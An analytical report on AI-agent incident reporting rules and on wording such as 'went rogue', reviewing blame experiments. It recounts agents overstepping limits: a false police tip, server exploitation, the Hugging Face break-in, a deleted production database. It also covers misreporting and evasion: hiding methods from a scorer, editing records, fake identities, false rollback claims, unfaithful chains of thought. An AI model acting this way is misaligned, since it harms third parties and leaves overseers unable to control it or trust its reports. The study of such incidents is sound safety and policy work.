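Anthropic disclosed the tip in a post on 9 October 2026. Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quote the post at length. In an automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the task of "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". One page was about an unsolved homicide and had a form for sending information to the police.

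Claude's instructions prohibited logins, new accounts, purchases, the entry of personal data and destructive submissions, but "did not rule out form submissions". On a tip form, Claude wrote that it might have information about the case. It added, "I recall seeing someone matching the description", and named the street given on the page. The page did not describe a perpetrator. Claude left the optional name and contact fields blank and submitted the tip at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July. The tip ended up as spam and never reached an investigator.

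Anthropic said that Claude had apparently been producing example content for its task "rather than trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal", and that this view might change with further analysis. The explanation is plausible because the task called for examples, but it concerns only Claude's purpose. The statement to the police was false regardless of the purpose, and a detective reading it could not have known that it was an example.

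| Rule | Would the tip have triggered it? | Main reason | Deadline if it had |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE draft | Probably not | The form was open to the public, and no confidential information leaked | 2 October, counting four business days from discovery |
| EU AI Act | No | None of the listed harms followed | Without undue delay |
| California | No | The tip caused none of the required harm, and the false statement was not aimed at Anthropic's controls | 13 October |
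| New York | No | Same definition, and the law was not yet in effect | 1 October |

The result under SAFE depends on what "authorization" means. The police invited the public to use the form, so Claude did not have to bypass any access controls, but they did not invite made-up evidence. The tip was unauthorised access if permission to use the form covers only truthful submissions, but not if it covers anything the form will accept. The draft's rule on intent would not resolve this, because it applies only after an event has met a trigger. The tip might still count as a near miss, since a detective could have followed it up.

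California's law also has a gap for models trained with less computing power than its threshold. The law only "encouraged" Anthropic to report even critical safety incidents involving such models. Haiku 4.5 may be one of them, since it is small by the company's standards, but the accounts of the tip don't include how much computing power Anthropic used to train it.

Other cases in the same post fit SAFE far better. When Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, could not reach a tool on a university's website, it found a flaw in a script on the university's server and used the flaw to run commands there. This is plainly exploitation of a third party's system. Claude Mythos 5 obtained an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried a database "without paying the fee". The dashboard issued such tokens to any visitor, so that case again depends on whether automatically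 granted access counts as authorised. Neither case would be a critical safety incident in California or New York, because neither caused the kind of harm those laws require and neither model deceived Anthropic to get past its controls.

### Deadlines cannot shorten detection

The Philadelphia police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the tip unacceptable. Most of that delay came before Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude had sent it. Anthropic told the police on 7 October according to press reports, or on 8 October according to its own post, so reporting took another nine or ten days. If the tip had qualified, that would have been too slow under New York's limit or SAFE's, but within California's.

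These deadlines don't cover the 72 days, because they start only once somebody knows about the event. A duty to report quickly can even give a company a reason not to look for incidents. A rule that addressed detection would have to require developers to review the traces of agents with live internet access within a set time. Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its monitoring works. It has also built a tool to block such behaviour, which stopped every case in the post in the company's own test. Because the tool was built for those cases, the test doesn't show how well it would handle new ones.

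### A duty without a definition

On the day of Anthropic's post, the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, announced a much wider duty: "SI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" ("SI" is the administration's term for AI). *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) prints the full statement. The statement calls notification "not optional", but it does not define an incident or specify a penalty, and its only deadline is "immediately".

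The task force obviously meant to include the tip, but a company could not be sure of that from the wording. Since the tip went to spam and did hardly any harm, it would qualify as an incident under the AI Incident Database's definition but probably not under the OECD's. Taken literally, the wording could also cover any wrong answer from a chatbot. Companies that take the duty seriously might flood the government with trivial reports, while others could decide for themselves what to leave out.

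The statement calls Anthropic's cases "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". "Fraudulent" normally implies an intention to deceive, and Anthropic says there was apparently no such intention behind the tip. The word may describe the tip's falsehood better than the motive behind it. It would also be a poor trigger for a reporting duty, because a company could avoid reporting by disputing the intention.

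Curi and colleagues also report that an Anthropic model in testing had submitted 20 applications for non-immigrant visas through the State Department's public form, 19 in August and one in May. The department processed none of them and found no breach of its systems. According to Slashdot, Anthropic had seen models wrongly submit forms "three times", in two public evaluations and in internal use. Since there were 20 visa applications alone, "three" probably refers to the settings rather than the forms. A rule that requires companies to report each incident has to specify whether to count settings or forms.

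### What a stress test of triggers found

Gomez and colleagues examined whether triggers catch the events they are meant to. They designed a framework of eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, then applied it to ten documented cases and variations on them. At each step they asked what evidence would have been available at the time. The outcome was "escalate" for five cases, "alert" (share information or offer support) for two and "discard" for three.

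The framework worked well on sudden, severe events in which the AI's part was clear, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Claude. Its definitions were weakest for large-scale manipulation and psychological harm. One case involved the roughly 500,000 people a week who, by OpenAI's estimate, used ChatGPT while showing risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. No single conversation would cross a threshold, and the incident had no definite start. The harm also scored only 3 out of 5 in several categories, and the scale could not combine those scores. The case reached "escalate" only because the framework allows coders to assess related events as a group.

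Loss of control is not on their list of weakly defined areas, but one case they filed under it suggests that it also needs a clearer definition. In that case, a coding agent researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution. The framework requires immediate escalation for loss of developer control, yet this case produced only an alert. Nobody had identified the agent's operator or the underlying model, so it would have been hard to establish who had lost control of what.

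The other agent case was a near miss. In under three minutes, security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, an online platform for agents, and obtained 1.5 million access tokens. They did little damage, but someone else could have done much more. The case triggered an alert under the framework, which has a criterion for near misses, whereas Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI rule that requires companies to report near misses.

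The criteria leave out intent because investigators can rarely determine it when they first assess an event. The same practical reason supports SAFE's rule. International health rules likewise require countries to report certain outbreaks whether the cause was natural or deliberate.

The results are only suggestive. The team tested its own framework, not the laws, and other assessors might have judged the same ten cases differently. Its criticisms of the laws rest on its reading of their text, which was not always accurate. For instance, it quotes California's clause on model weights as covering property damage, but the enacted clause covers only death and bodily injury. The law is therefore even narrower than the team thought, which strengthens its main complaint that companies often don't have to report until harm has occurred.

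Their complaint about grouping applies to agents. California's definition of catastrophic risk refers to "a single incident", with no provision for adding up small ones. Under such a rule, twenty visa applications and one police tip would each be trivial, even if the same fault in testing had caused them all. EU rules already require banks and other financial firms to combine computer failures that share a root cause. The rules also set thresholds well below catastrophe, such as a failure that affects more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients, or a disruption longer than 24 hours. A similar rule could require AI developers to file a report once an agent had submitted a certain number of unapproved forms, whatever the consequences of each.

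Such a rule would have to apply to developers, because outsiders seldom have the necessary records. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers are usually the only ones who can see a problem before it causes harm, and that they have the least reason to report it. In Philadelphia, the police had the tip for 81 days without knowing that a model had written it. The State Department had 20 visa applications but no apparent reason to connect them with a homicide case in another city.

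## The dispute over "going rogue" and other mental words

On 23 September 2026 the Associated Press (AP), whose stylebook many American newsrooms follow, posted a reminder that "artificial intelligence systems do not think, feel, want or understand". It told journalists to avoid language that gives such systems human characteristics (Landymore, 2026, *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown*).

AP's first guidance on AI, which Meir announced in *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*, already warned against attributing human characteristics to these systems or using gendered pronouns for them. In May 2026 AP added an entry for "AI agent". According to Roush's *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry* (2026), the entry describes systems designed to act autonomously for a person or institution, and advises writers to explain the specific use. AP's guidance therefore lets writers say that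 an agent acts, but discourages them from saying that it wants something.

AP also says journalists should instead explain what a system does, how well it performs, who built it and whom it could affect, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'*. This is good advice for introducing a product but incomplete for reporting an incident. A story about the Replit deletion could follow all of it and still omit the code freeze.

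Several people who work for AI developers objected to the post. Alan Rozenshtein of Anthropic doubted that a style book should make such confident metaphysical claims. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, pointed out that people routinely use mental words without meaning them literally, and that an AP film review had described the fictional robot Optimus Prime as mourning and loving. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that AIs "clearly think and understand". All three have employers with an interest in the question, but Shevlin's argument, unlike Ball's, doesn't depend on whether AI has a mind.

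### What critics object to

One objection is that mental words are false when applied to machines. *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, from the American privacy group EPIC, says that generative AI "does not (and cannot) feel, understand, or intend anything". The objection is strongest against words for feelings, such as "panicked", which no log can confirm. Davis, in *AI needs a new vocabulary*, argues that attributing intentions and emotions to machines can exaggerate the threat. It can also play down the problem, because "panicked" makes an agent sound like a nervous trainee rather than a product with access to live data.

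The objection is weaker against "want" and "understand", because these words have more than one meaning. No incident report can establish that an agent wants something if wanting requires a felt desire, but a trace can show it if wanting means trying one route after another to reach the same outcome. Landymore, who sides with AP, acknowledges that philosophers and scientists still debate whether AI models think or feel. Someone writing an incident report doesn't have to settle that debate, but does have to make clear which meaning applies.

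Another objection is that the words move responsibility from companies to software. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) gives the fullest version. The phrase "AI makes a decision" in a policy document blurs the system's output with somebody's decision to use it. People choose the training data, objectives, thresholds and setting. Brookings therefore recommends verbs such as "classify", "score" and "rank" for systems, and would reserve "decide" for human or institutional acts with legal or material effects. It would replace "AI verifies identity" with a sentence that names the contractor, the developer, the face-matching algorithm and its threshold.

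This works well for a benefits office that acts on a score. It is harder to apply to agents because their output often takes effect without a person acting on it. No person decided to delete Lemkin's database. A writer who follows the Brookings rule would have to look further back for a human decision, and would find Replit's choice to let the agent run commands on live data without approval. That finding is useful, but the writer still needs a verb for what the agent did.

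Anika Collier Navaroli, who wrote the Columbia Journalism Review column, argues that journalists add to the problem when they borrow the companies' humanising language. She compares the agents to a child in her family who got onto a hotel's Wi-Fi by remembering that the password was a last name and room number. Nobody would write that the child had "escaped containment". The comparison makes the headlines seem exaggerated, but Navaroli explains the child's success by pattern recognition and "a ton of motivation", so it doesn't show that a writer can describe such behaviour without attributing motives. She also recommends the artist and critic Eryk Salvaggio, whose essay *Models Don't Go Rogue* objects to the phrase.

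A writer can attribute a goal to an agent without excusing anyone. A dog's owner may have to pay for the neighbour's chickens that the dog killed, even though everyone agrees that the dog wanted them. The risk is that readers will blame the company less when a sentence mentions only the agent, though experiments are needed to show whether they do. In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that AI agents in its research environment had sent training and evaluation data to outside services "when they shouldn't have". A fuller sentence would begin with OpenAI giving the agents internet access and then state what the agents sent.

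Critics also object that mental words hide causes. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) says the phrase is good for clickbait but obscures "a multitude of important issues". Like "pilot error", it can lead people to stop investigating before they have examined the agent's instructions, access or training.

The evidence behind such words is often thin as well. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues compare research on AI "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers do not share, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Some of those projects reported that apes could sign sentences. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, he found that the trainers had prompted much of the signing. Summerfield and colleagues argue that researchers studying scheming similarly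 attribute human traits too readily, rely on anecdotes and lack a strong theory of what they are looking for. They want the research to continue with more rigorous methods.

Their criticism applies to part of the evidence on the Hugging Face break-in, which consists of anecdotes without a comparison group.

### Did the agents break a restriction?

Higgins (2026), in *There are no "rogue" AI agents*, argues that people use "rogue" for actions that are "unexpected—but not restricted". He defines a rogue agent as one that independently decides to do something prohibited. He was writing about incidents OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, in which agents with routine data-collection tasks used hacking techniques after websites failed to give them the information.

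The question is still open for those incidents. Higgins infers that there were no restrictions from a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a review of agents' internet use. Altman did not mention in that statement what the agents' instructions allowed. Higgins also suggests that OpenAI may have wanted to see whether the agents would hack, but he offers no direct evidence. Prompts are also not the only possible limit, because laws against breaking into computers apply to a company whether or not it mentions them in its prompts.

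The claim does not hold for the July attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues reported that the instructions allowed the agents to exploit one vulnerability and warned that any other approach would fail the task. Some agents treated the attack as forbidden. One refused to take part because, in the investigators' paraphrase, this was "malicious activity". Another avoided rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines, though it kept using credentials it had no right to.

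Whether the agents acted "independently" is harder to judge. No person ordered the attack, but 25 of the 100 agents whose stated reasons the investigators classified cited an assignment from another agent or a division of labour. The investigators note that agents may have taken requests on the message board as instructions, and one OpenAI researcher told them that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. The July agents therefore did something prohibited and acted independently of people, but they did not act independently of one another.

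### The case for goals and motives

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known defence of mental words for machines. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987) he distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the *physical stance*, a person predicts its behaviour from its materials and the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, a person assumes it will work as designed, for example, that an alarm clock will ring at the set time. From the *intentional stance*, a person treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expects it to act accordingly.

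Somebody playing chess against a computer can't trace its millions of calculations, but can assume it is trying to win and predict that it will take an undefended queen. Dennett held that a system has beliefs if this method reliably predicts its behaviour, and that nothing else is required. The method adds little for a thermostat, because an engineer can already predict everything it will do from its design.

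The method can improve predictions of what agents will do, as the case of the July agents shows. If they had the goal of passing their tasks and believed that an automated scorer would read their records, they would be expected to hold back a correct flag that they had obtained the wrong way, look for the scorer's code, and warn newcomers not to look at the flag, since seeing it would count against them. Wijk and colleagues reported all of these behaviours. OpenAI ran no such check, and somebody who knew only that fact would have expected the agents to submit their flags within hours.

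This explanation was made to fit events that had already happened, which is easier than predicting them. A proper test would give new agents the same tasks and tell half of them that nobody would read their records. If the explanation is right, the agents told this should submit the flag. Outsiders can't run this test on the main model because OpenAI has blocked access to it.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, defended such language in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*. She said agents' structural similarities to humans make it "silly to not talk about agents as having motives and goals". Developers first train a model to imitate human text, which gives it concepts such as sacrifice. They then reward it for succeeding at difficult tasks, which produces software that can pursue goals creatively.

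Cotra also distinguished habits from plans. OpenAI's account indicates that some training runs had rewarded breaking out of sandboxes and perhaps also making message boards, so an agent might do these things out of something like habit. But training could not have rewarded the whole plan, because no agent had attacked Hugging Face in training. Anyone who avoids words such as "goal" and lists only learned behaviours will have trouble anticipating the next new step.

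Cotra and Patel were also wary of assuming that agents have *human* motives. Cotra called the agents' drives alien in many ways. Patel admitted he had expected any conspiracy among agents to collapse as soon as one reported the others. No agent did so, perhaps because they were copies of the same few models working from similar prompts. Patel had predicted wrongly because he treated the agents as human-like conspirators, so by Dennett's standard that description was poor.

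Patel's earlier written account, which described a series of "secret AI civilizations", had drawn much more criticism. Hurley (2026), in *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI*, reports that Anil Seth, who studies consciousness, called the account "dangerously misleading". Seth agreed that the agents had done "unexpectedly bad things" and that testing needed to improve, so he objected to the language rather than the concern. "Civilization" is also harder to defend than "goal", because an investigator can't tell from it what to check.

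METR, where Cotra works, has proposed making motives part of formal investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, investigators should ask what "motives" drove an agent's misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced them. They would need to:

- run the models involved in similar situations;
- read complete transcripts and interview staff;
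- search the training data for similar incidents;
- ideally, find out how the behaviour changes when parts of the training data are removed.

This is a good answer to the complaint that mental words hide causes, because here the search for a motive leads back to the company's training. The title of METR's own post, from 28 July, uses the word "propensities", meaning tendencies to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. "Propensity" is the better word for a report because investigators can measure a propensity with reruns. A motive assigned too early can be wrong. For example, The Decoder's article said the agents' goal was to steal test solutions, which investigators corrected a month later.

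### Six words and what could replace them

The table applies the same test to six common words and gives a functional replacement for each.

| Word | Evidence it would need | Functional replacement | What the replacement loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided | The agent's reasoning compared options and selected one, and the matching action followed | "The agent's reasoning listed two options, and it carried out the second" | Brevity, and the idea that the agent could have done otherwise |
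| Knew | The information was in the model's input, and its later output relied on it | "The freeze was in the model's input, and its plan mentioned it" | The blame that comes with acting against one's knowledge |
| Lied | The statement was false, the agent had the correct information, and records or reruns connect the falsehood with an intended effect on the recipient | "The agent reported that the tests had passed, although its log recorded a failure" | The difference between deception and a careless error |
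| Concealed | The agent had the information and withheld, altered or disguised it in a way that kept a particular audience from seeing it | "The agent removed the failed command from the summary it gave the user" | The purpose of avoiding detection |
| Wanted | The agent pursued the same outcome by different routes after obstacles, and stopped when it succeeded | "After two refusals, the agent tried a third way to get the file" | The prediction that it would try a fourth |
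| Went rogue | A limit existed, the agent had information about it and crossed it, and no person or attacker directed it to | "The agent acted outside its written instructions, and no person had told it to" | Urgency, and the suggestion that people had lost control |

The last column is a reason to keep some of the original words when the evidence is good enough. If reruns show that an agent gives false test results only when a failure would end its task, "deceived the user" is more informative than "gave false information". The weaker wording is safer when an investigator has one transcript and no reruns.

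The evidence that an agent "lied" is usually incomplete. Replit's agent gave false information about the rollback, but nobody has shown that it had the correct information. Claude's tip to the Philadelphia police was also false, but the model may have been producing example content. "Made a false statement" fits both cases.

Anyone who writes that an agent "concealed" something has to specify from whom. In the July cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, agents that wrote about altering their records were always trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. It is therefore accurate to write that these agents tried to conceal their methods from the scorer, but the evidence does not show that they tried to conceal them from OpenAI. The disguised change to Hugging Face's code needs its own entry because human reviewers could have read its description.

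"Decided" can be correct even if the agent never acted on its decision. One July agent wrote that it would go through with an experiment likely to ruin its own task. In the interview, Cotra said that it "ultimately decides to go through with it". According to the investigators' report, the AI analyst's write-up does not make clear whether anyone confirmed that the agent ran the experiment. An editor should report the decision and describe the action as unconfirmed.

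Some mental words add a feeling to an otherwise accurate description. Another agent had proposed scripts that would send the others information about the scorer after it submitted its answer, but it dropped a riskier version near the end of its run. In its reasoning, it estimated a more than 10% chance of spoiling its own submission and a less than 5% chance that the test would help. Cotra said it had "chickened out". A report could instead say that the agent "withdrew after estimating that the risk outweighed the benefit", which leaves out the fear and keeps the comparison that another investigator could use.

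Another problem with "went rogue" is that specialists use "rogue" in different ways. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* summarises METR's finding that models at four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start "minimal rogue deployments", in which they would pursue independent goals such as acquiring more computing power. This finding is about what models could do, not about an incident that occurred. OWASP's risk list includes the Replit deletion under "Rogue Agents", although the agent in that case was not pursuing independent goals. A database that used "rogue" as a category would mix these two meanings.

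### What written reasoning can support

Much of the evidence for using these words comes from chains of thought. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested how far a reader can rely on them. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, then looked at the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%.

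The percentages may not apply to the July agents, because both models are much older. The result still shows why silence is weak evidence. A code freeze may have affected what an agent did even if the agent's reasoning never mentions it. A written plan followed by the matching action is better evidence, because the two support each other.

The July agents were unusually open. At least 20% of those in the dataset expressed a clear interest in altering the record of their actions, yet they seemed to have no interest in altering their reasoning, even though a scorer with full access could have read that too. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but suggest it may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought.

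Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that when they penalised a model for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without writing about it. So a chain of thought that shows no misbehaviour is weaker evidence that there was none if the developer has trained the model on its reasoning. An incident report should mention whether the developer did this, so that readers can compare incidents across companies. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and recommended treating the tools that record these systems' activity as critical to security and protecting them.

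Even honest reasoning can be hard to interpret. The July agents wrote in clipped fragments, and the investigators marked passages they could not understand. Before agreeing to the ruinous experiment, the agent noted an "emotional check" and wrote that its "gut" was against it. Models learn such phrases from human text, so the phrases do not prove that the agent felt reluctant. An investigator can, however, verify that it asked to delay the experiment by two hours.

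Motives are also hard to identify because the same reasoning can fit two of them. One agent agreed to give up its remaining attempts so that the others could learn about the scorer. It wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It may have had a tendency to help the group, or it may have calculated that it had nothing to lose because it expected the scorer to fail it anyway. If an agent that still expected to pass did the same, a tendency to help would be the more likely explanation.

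### When mechanistic wording misleads

Some critics would remove even functional words. In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, Bender and Inie (2026) suggest "text input" for "prompt", "success condition" for "goal" and "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator" for "AI agent". They accept that some substitutes are clunky, but argue that the extra effort makes people think about what the technology does. Some are clear improvements. For example, "The students used ChatGPT" makes it clearer who acted than "ChatGPT assisted students" does.

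Using "success condition" would have misdescribed what happened in July, however, because the agents spent days trying to satisfy a condition that existed only in their reasoning. To explain this, a report needs a word such as "expected" or "believed", or a longer phrase with the same meaning.

Mechanistic wording can also hide how an agent adapts. Techdirt recounts a report by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, about an agent that tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. The agent researched the project's maintainers and created several fake identities to persuade one of them to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

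A purely mechanistic report might state that the system created accounts, submitted code and later sent edits to a website. This is accurate, but it could equally describe routine maintenance. It omits the important fact that the edits came after the challenge and made the earlier activity look harmless. A functional report can include the order and the effect without claiming that the agent feared getting caught.

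The same article describes OpenAI agents that used an old German-language wiki as a message board. In May they created an account whose name looked the same as an administrator's but contained a Cyrillic letter. "The system registered a username with a Cyrillic character" would leave out the resemblance. "The agent tricked the wiki's users" would mean that the agent intended to deceive people and succeeded, although the original report describes the agents' reasons as unknown. "The agent registered a name nearly identical to the administrator's, for unknown reasons" avoids both problems.

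A report can hide repetition just as easily by treating each command as a separate event. The first July scripts for studying the scorer reported only that some process had read the flag file. Other agents built on them, and a later version showed the beginning of the command that ran the scorer. An editor who saw only one script might record it as a minor test and miss that the agents were learning from one another's results.

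Technical-sounding words can also imply intention. Higgins reproduces a post that calls OpenAI's agents "botnets scanning for exploits, by design". A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that follows its operator's commands. The comparison suggests that OpenAI intended the intrusions, but the post gives no evidence of that. The comparison also leaves out that the agents turned to hacking only after ordinary methods had failed. A report can show that change of method by listing each obstacle, what the agent did next and how many times it tried.

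## Experiments on how wording changes readers' judgements

Critics of phrases such as "went rogue" expect them to lead readers to blame the software and excuse the company. Several experimenters have tested parts of this claim, usually by giving groups of people different versions of a short story and comparing the groups' ratings. Few of the stories are about AI agents, so the results may not apply to them.

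The experiments also measured different judgements, and a change in one is not evidence of a change in the others. *Severity* is how bad a reader thinks an event was, and *blame* is how far the reader holds somebody at fault. A flood can be severe with nobody to blame, and a driver who runs a red light deserves blame even if the road was empty. Readers also judge *causation* (what brought the event about) and *trust* (whether they would rely on the system).

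### Agentive sentences about people

In an *agentive* sentence, the grammatical subject does the action. Fausey and Boroditsky (2010), in *How much for a transitive?*, gave 236 Stanford students a story in which a Mrs. Smith accidentally starts a fire in a restaurant. In the agentive version, "she toppled the candle and ignited the whole tablecloth too". In the other version, "the candle toppled and the whole tablecloth ignited too". Both versions used the same nouns, verbs and adjectives.

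Readers of the agentive version blamed Mrs. Smith more, with an average rating of 4.83 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.01 for readers of the other version. They also wanted her to pay more of the $1,500 damage, $935 compared with $689. Each difference is about half a standard deviation (a measure of how much individual answers vary), which researchers conventionally call a medium effect.

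In a second study, 179 students also learned how much an independent panel had blamed Mrs. Smith. The agentive version still raised the average payment, from $578 to $731. The panel's verdict had a larger effect, since students asked for $426 when the panel assigned her little blame and $974 when it assigned her a lot.

The third study used a real event, the 2004 Super Bowl show in which Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast on live television. The 589 participants read either that he "tore part of the bodice" or that "part of the bodice tore". Those who read the agentive version assigned him 39% of the blame rather than 30%, and fined him 53% more on average. The effect was similar for people who also watched a video. Publishing an AI agent's logs next to a report might therefore not cancel the effect of the report's wording.

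The paired sentences don't mean exactly the same thing. "The candle toppled" leaves open whether Mrs. Smith touched it, and readers may reasonably take the wording as a hint about what happened. Fausey and Boroditsky acknowledge this. Someone who reads "the database was deleted" may likewise infer that the writer doesn't know what deleted it.

Judgement can also shape wording. Fausey and Boroditsky found that London's Old Bailey court convicted in 76% of cases whose records contained "broke it" and in 70% of those with "it broke". But speakers may have chosen "broke it" because the defendant was guilty. *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?* supports that possibility. People who watched an event were more likely to describe it with agentive verbs if they thought the outcome was intentional. If agentive incident reports come with harsher verdicts on the developer, the verdicts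 may therefore have influenced the wording.

Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić (2022), in *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame*, repeated the two restaurant studies in English and Croatian. The original findings held among English speakers in the United States. Among Croatian students, the agentive version had a smaller effect on blame and no effect on the payment. FORRT's replication atlas, in *Subtle linguistic cues influence perceived blame and financial liability*, lists the outcome as "mixed", which is fair for the two languages together but obscures the clear result in English.

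Making the victim the focus of a sentence may shift blame onto them. Rutgers' *Research* page on news coverage of traffic crashes explains that headlines often focus on the person walking or cycling, and that the focus of a sentence tends to receive more blame. In an experiment, readers of standard coverage tended to blame the pedestrian. An equivalent headline about an AI agent would be "Founder loses database during AI coding session", which makes the customer the subject and mentions no company. The crash experiment gives some reason to avoid that headline, though it did not test stories about AI.

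### Agentive sentences about AI

Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, applied the same idea to a chatbot called Dr. A.I. The chatbot recommends a dangerous home cure for a cold. Several people who follow the advice end up in hospital, and one person dies. Of 157 students at the University of South Carolina, 122 finished the study and could recall the key details.

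In the agentive version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended a dangerous home cure". In the version that treats the AI as a tool, the recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I." The students rated each party's responsibility for the outcome from 1 to 100, and also rated their own experience with AI.

| Average responsibility | AI as agent | AI as tool |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | 49.9 | 49.1 |
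| The company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| The patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

The averages barely differ. Petersen and Almor argue that averages are uninformative here because many answers clustered at 0, 50 or 100, so they used a regression suited to such data. The regression showed that students with little AI experience gave the AI more responsibility in the agentive version, while more experienced students did not. If the effect of wording did not depend on experience, chance would produce a result this strong about 3% of the time.

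Petersen and Almor also conclude that all the students held the company less responsible after reading the agentive version, and that this effect was stronger among the more experienced. This finding would support critics of agentive language, but the evidence for it is weak. On average, students who read the agentive version held the company slightly more responsible. In the regression, the coefficient for wording and the coefficient for how its effect changes with experience have opposite signs, which does not fit an effect that runs in the same direction for everyone and grows with experience.

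The two versions differ in content as well as grammar. Only the agentive version calls the advice an error and says that the AI "tried" to help and used what it "knew". The other mentions "the company's data", which the agentive version leaves out. Any of these differences could have changed the ratings.

The clearest result, which doesn't depend on wording, is that less experienced students held the AI more responsible. The least experienced quarter gave it an average of 60 points of responsibility, and the most experienced quarter gave it 34. But half the students rated their own experience at 10 or lower out of 100, so even the top quarter may have little in common with engineers or database editors.

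### General descriptions of AI and robots

A larger experiment found little effect. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) analysed the answers of 815 US residents before and after they read seven or eight pages about AI. Four groups read neutral articles about either language models or recommendation systems, which suggest films or products. The articles had either anthropomorphic or edited wording. For example, one version states that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", which the edited version replaces with "the mechanisms behind them".

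Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect and no effect. This let them find evidence of no effect, which is stronger than failing to find an effect. For the two technologies combined, the evidence favoured little or no effect on 12 of 13 outcomes, including responsibility for harms and worry about losing control of AI. It was inconclusive on whether AI will match human teachers. For language models alone, it was also inconclusive on the user's responsibility, the AI's responsibility, and worry about losing control.

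A fifth group read warnings about catastrophic risks from AI. Their view of AI's effect on society became more negative and they lost confidence in safety testing, so a single reading session can change opinions. But the warnings hardly changed how responsible they held users and developers. This may be because participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI by responsibility, and a ranking changes only when two parties swap places. The finding of no effect on responsibility is therefore weaker than the finding that the other groups' views of AI's effect on society did not change.

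The harm scenarios were worded the same for every group, so Hou and colleagues tested whether general articles affect later judgements of other events. People who read an incident report judge the event it describes, and wording could have a larger effect there.

O'Reilly, Marchesi and Wykowska (2025), in *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots*, ran seven experiments with stories in which a robot's or a person's action turned out well or badly. When the stories contained *mentalistic* descriptions, which refer to mental states, participants held the robot more responsible for bad results than for good ones. They rated people's bad results as more intentional than good ones, but did not do so for the robot. Readers can apparently hold a machine responsible without thinking it meant harm.

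The pattern reversed after the researchers removed descriptions of mental states from the stories. Participants attributed more intention to both robots and people for good results, and gave them more praise. O'Reilly and colleagues suggest that readers fall back on charitable explanations when a story mentions no guilty state of mind. If so, readers would judge an agent more generously after reading "the agent deleted the file" than "the agent ignored its orders and deleted the file". But the researchers also clarified the question about moral responsibility when they changed the stories, so the reversal can't be attributed to the stories' wording alone.

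For trust, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation*, found no overall effect. They showed 954 people, mostly from South Africa and the UK, eight pairs of invented products. In each pair, one product had an anthropomorphic description and the other did not, and chance determined which. Participants chose the product they would trust more, the one they expected to give its users better output, or both. The anthropomorphic wording took four forms:

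- a thinker, which might "know" or "believe";
- an actor, which might "monitor" or "choose";
- a biological system, with "neurons";
- a communicator, which might "tell" users things.

Participants were no more likely to choose a product when its description was anthropomorphic. The type of product, combined with the form of the wording, seemed to matter more, and age was the only demographic factor related to preferences. These were first impressions of imaginary products that had not failed, so a company might still lose more trust by reporting that its agent "lied" than by reporting that it "gave false information".

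### Changing the facts

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) varied what the AI did. In their first study, 50 people read about a user who asked an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts, a method the user had not suggested. On scales from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI at 80 and the user at 42 for causing the losses, and the AI at 78 and the user at 45 for blame. They also thought the AI was in a better position to foresee the result.

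In the next study, about 160 people each read one of three versions:

| Who chose the goal and the means | AI, causation | User, causation | AI, blame | User, blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user chose both | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| The user chose the goal, the AI chose hacking | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| The AI chose both | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

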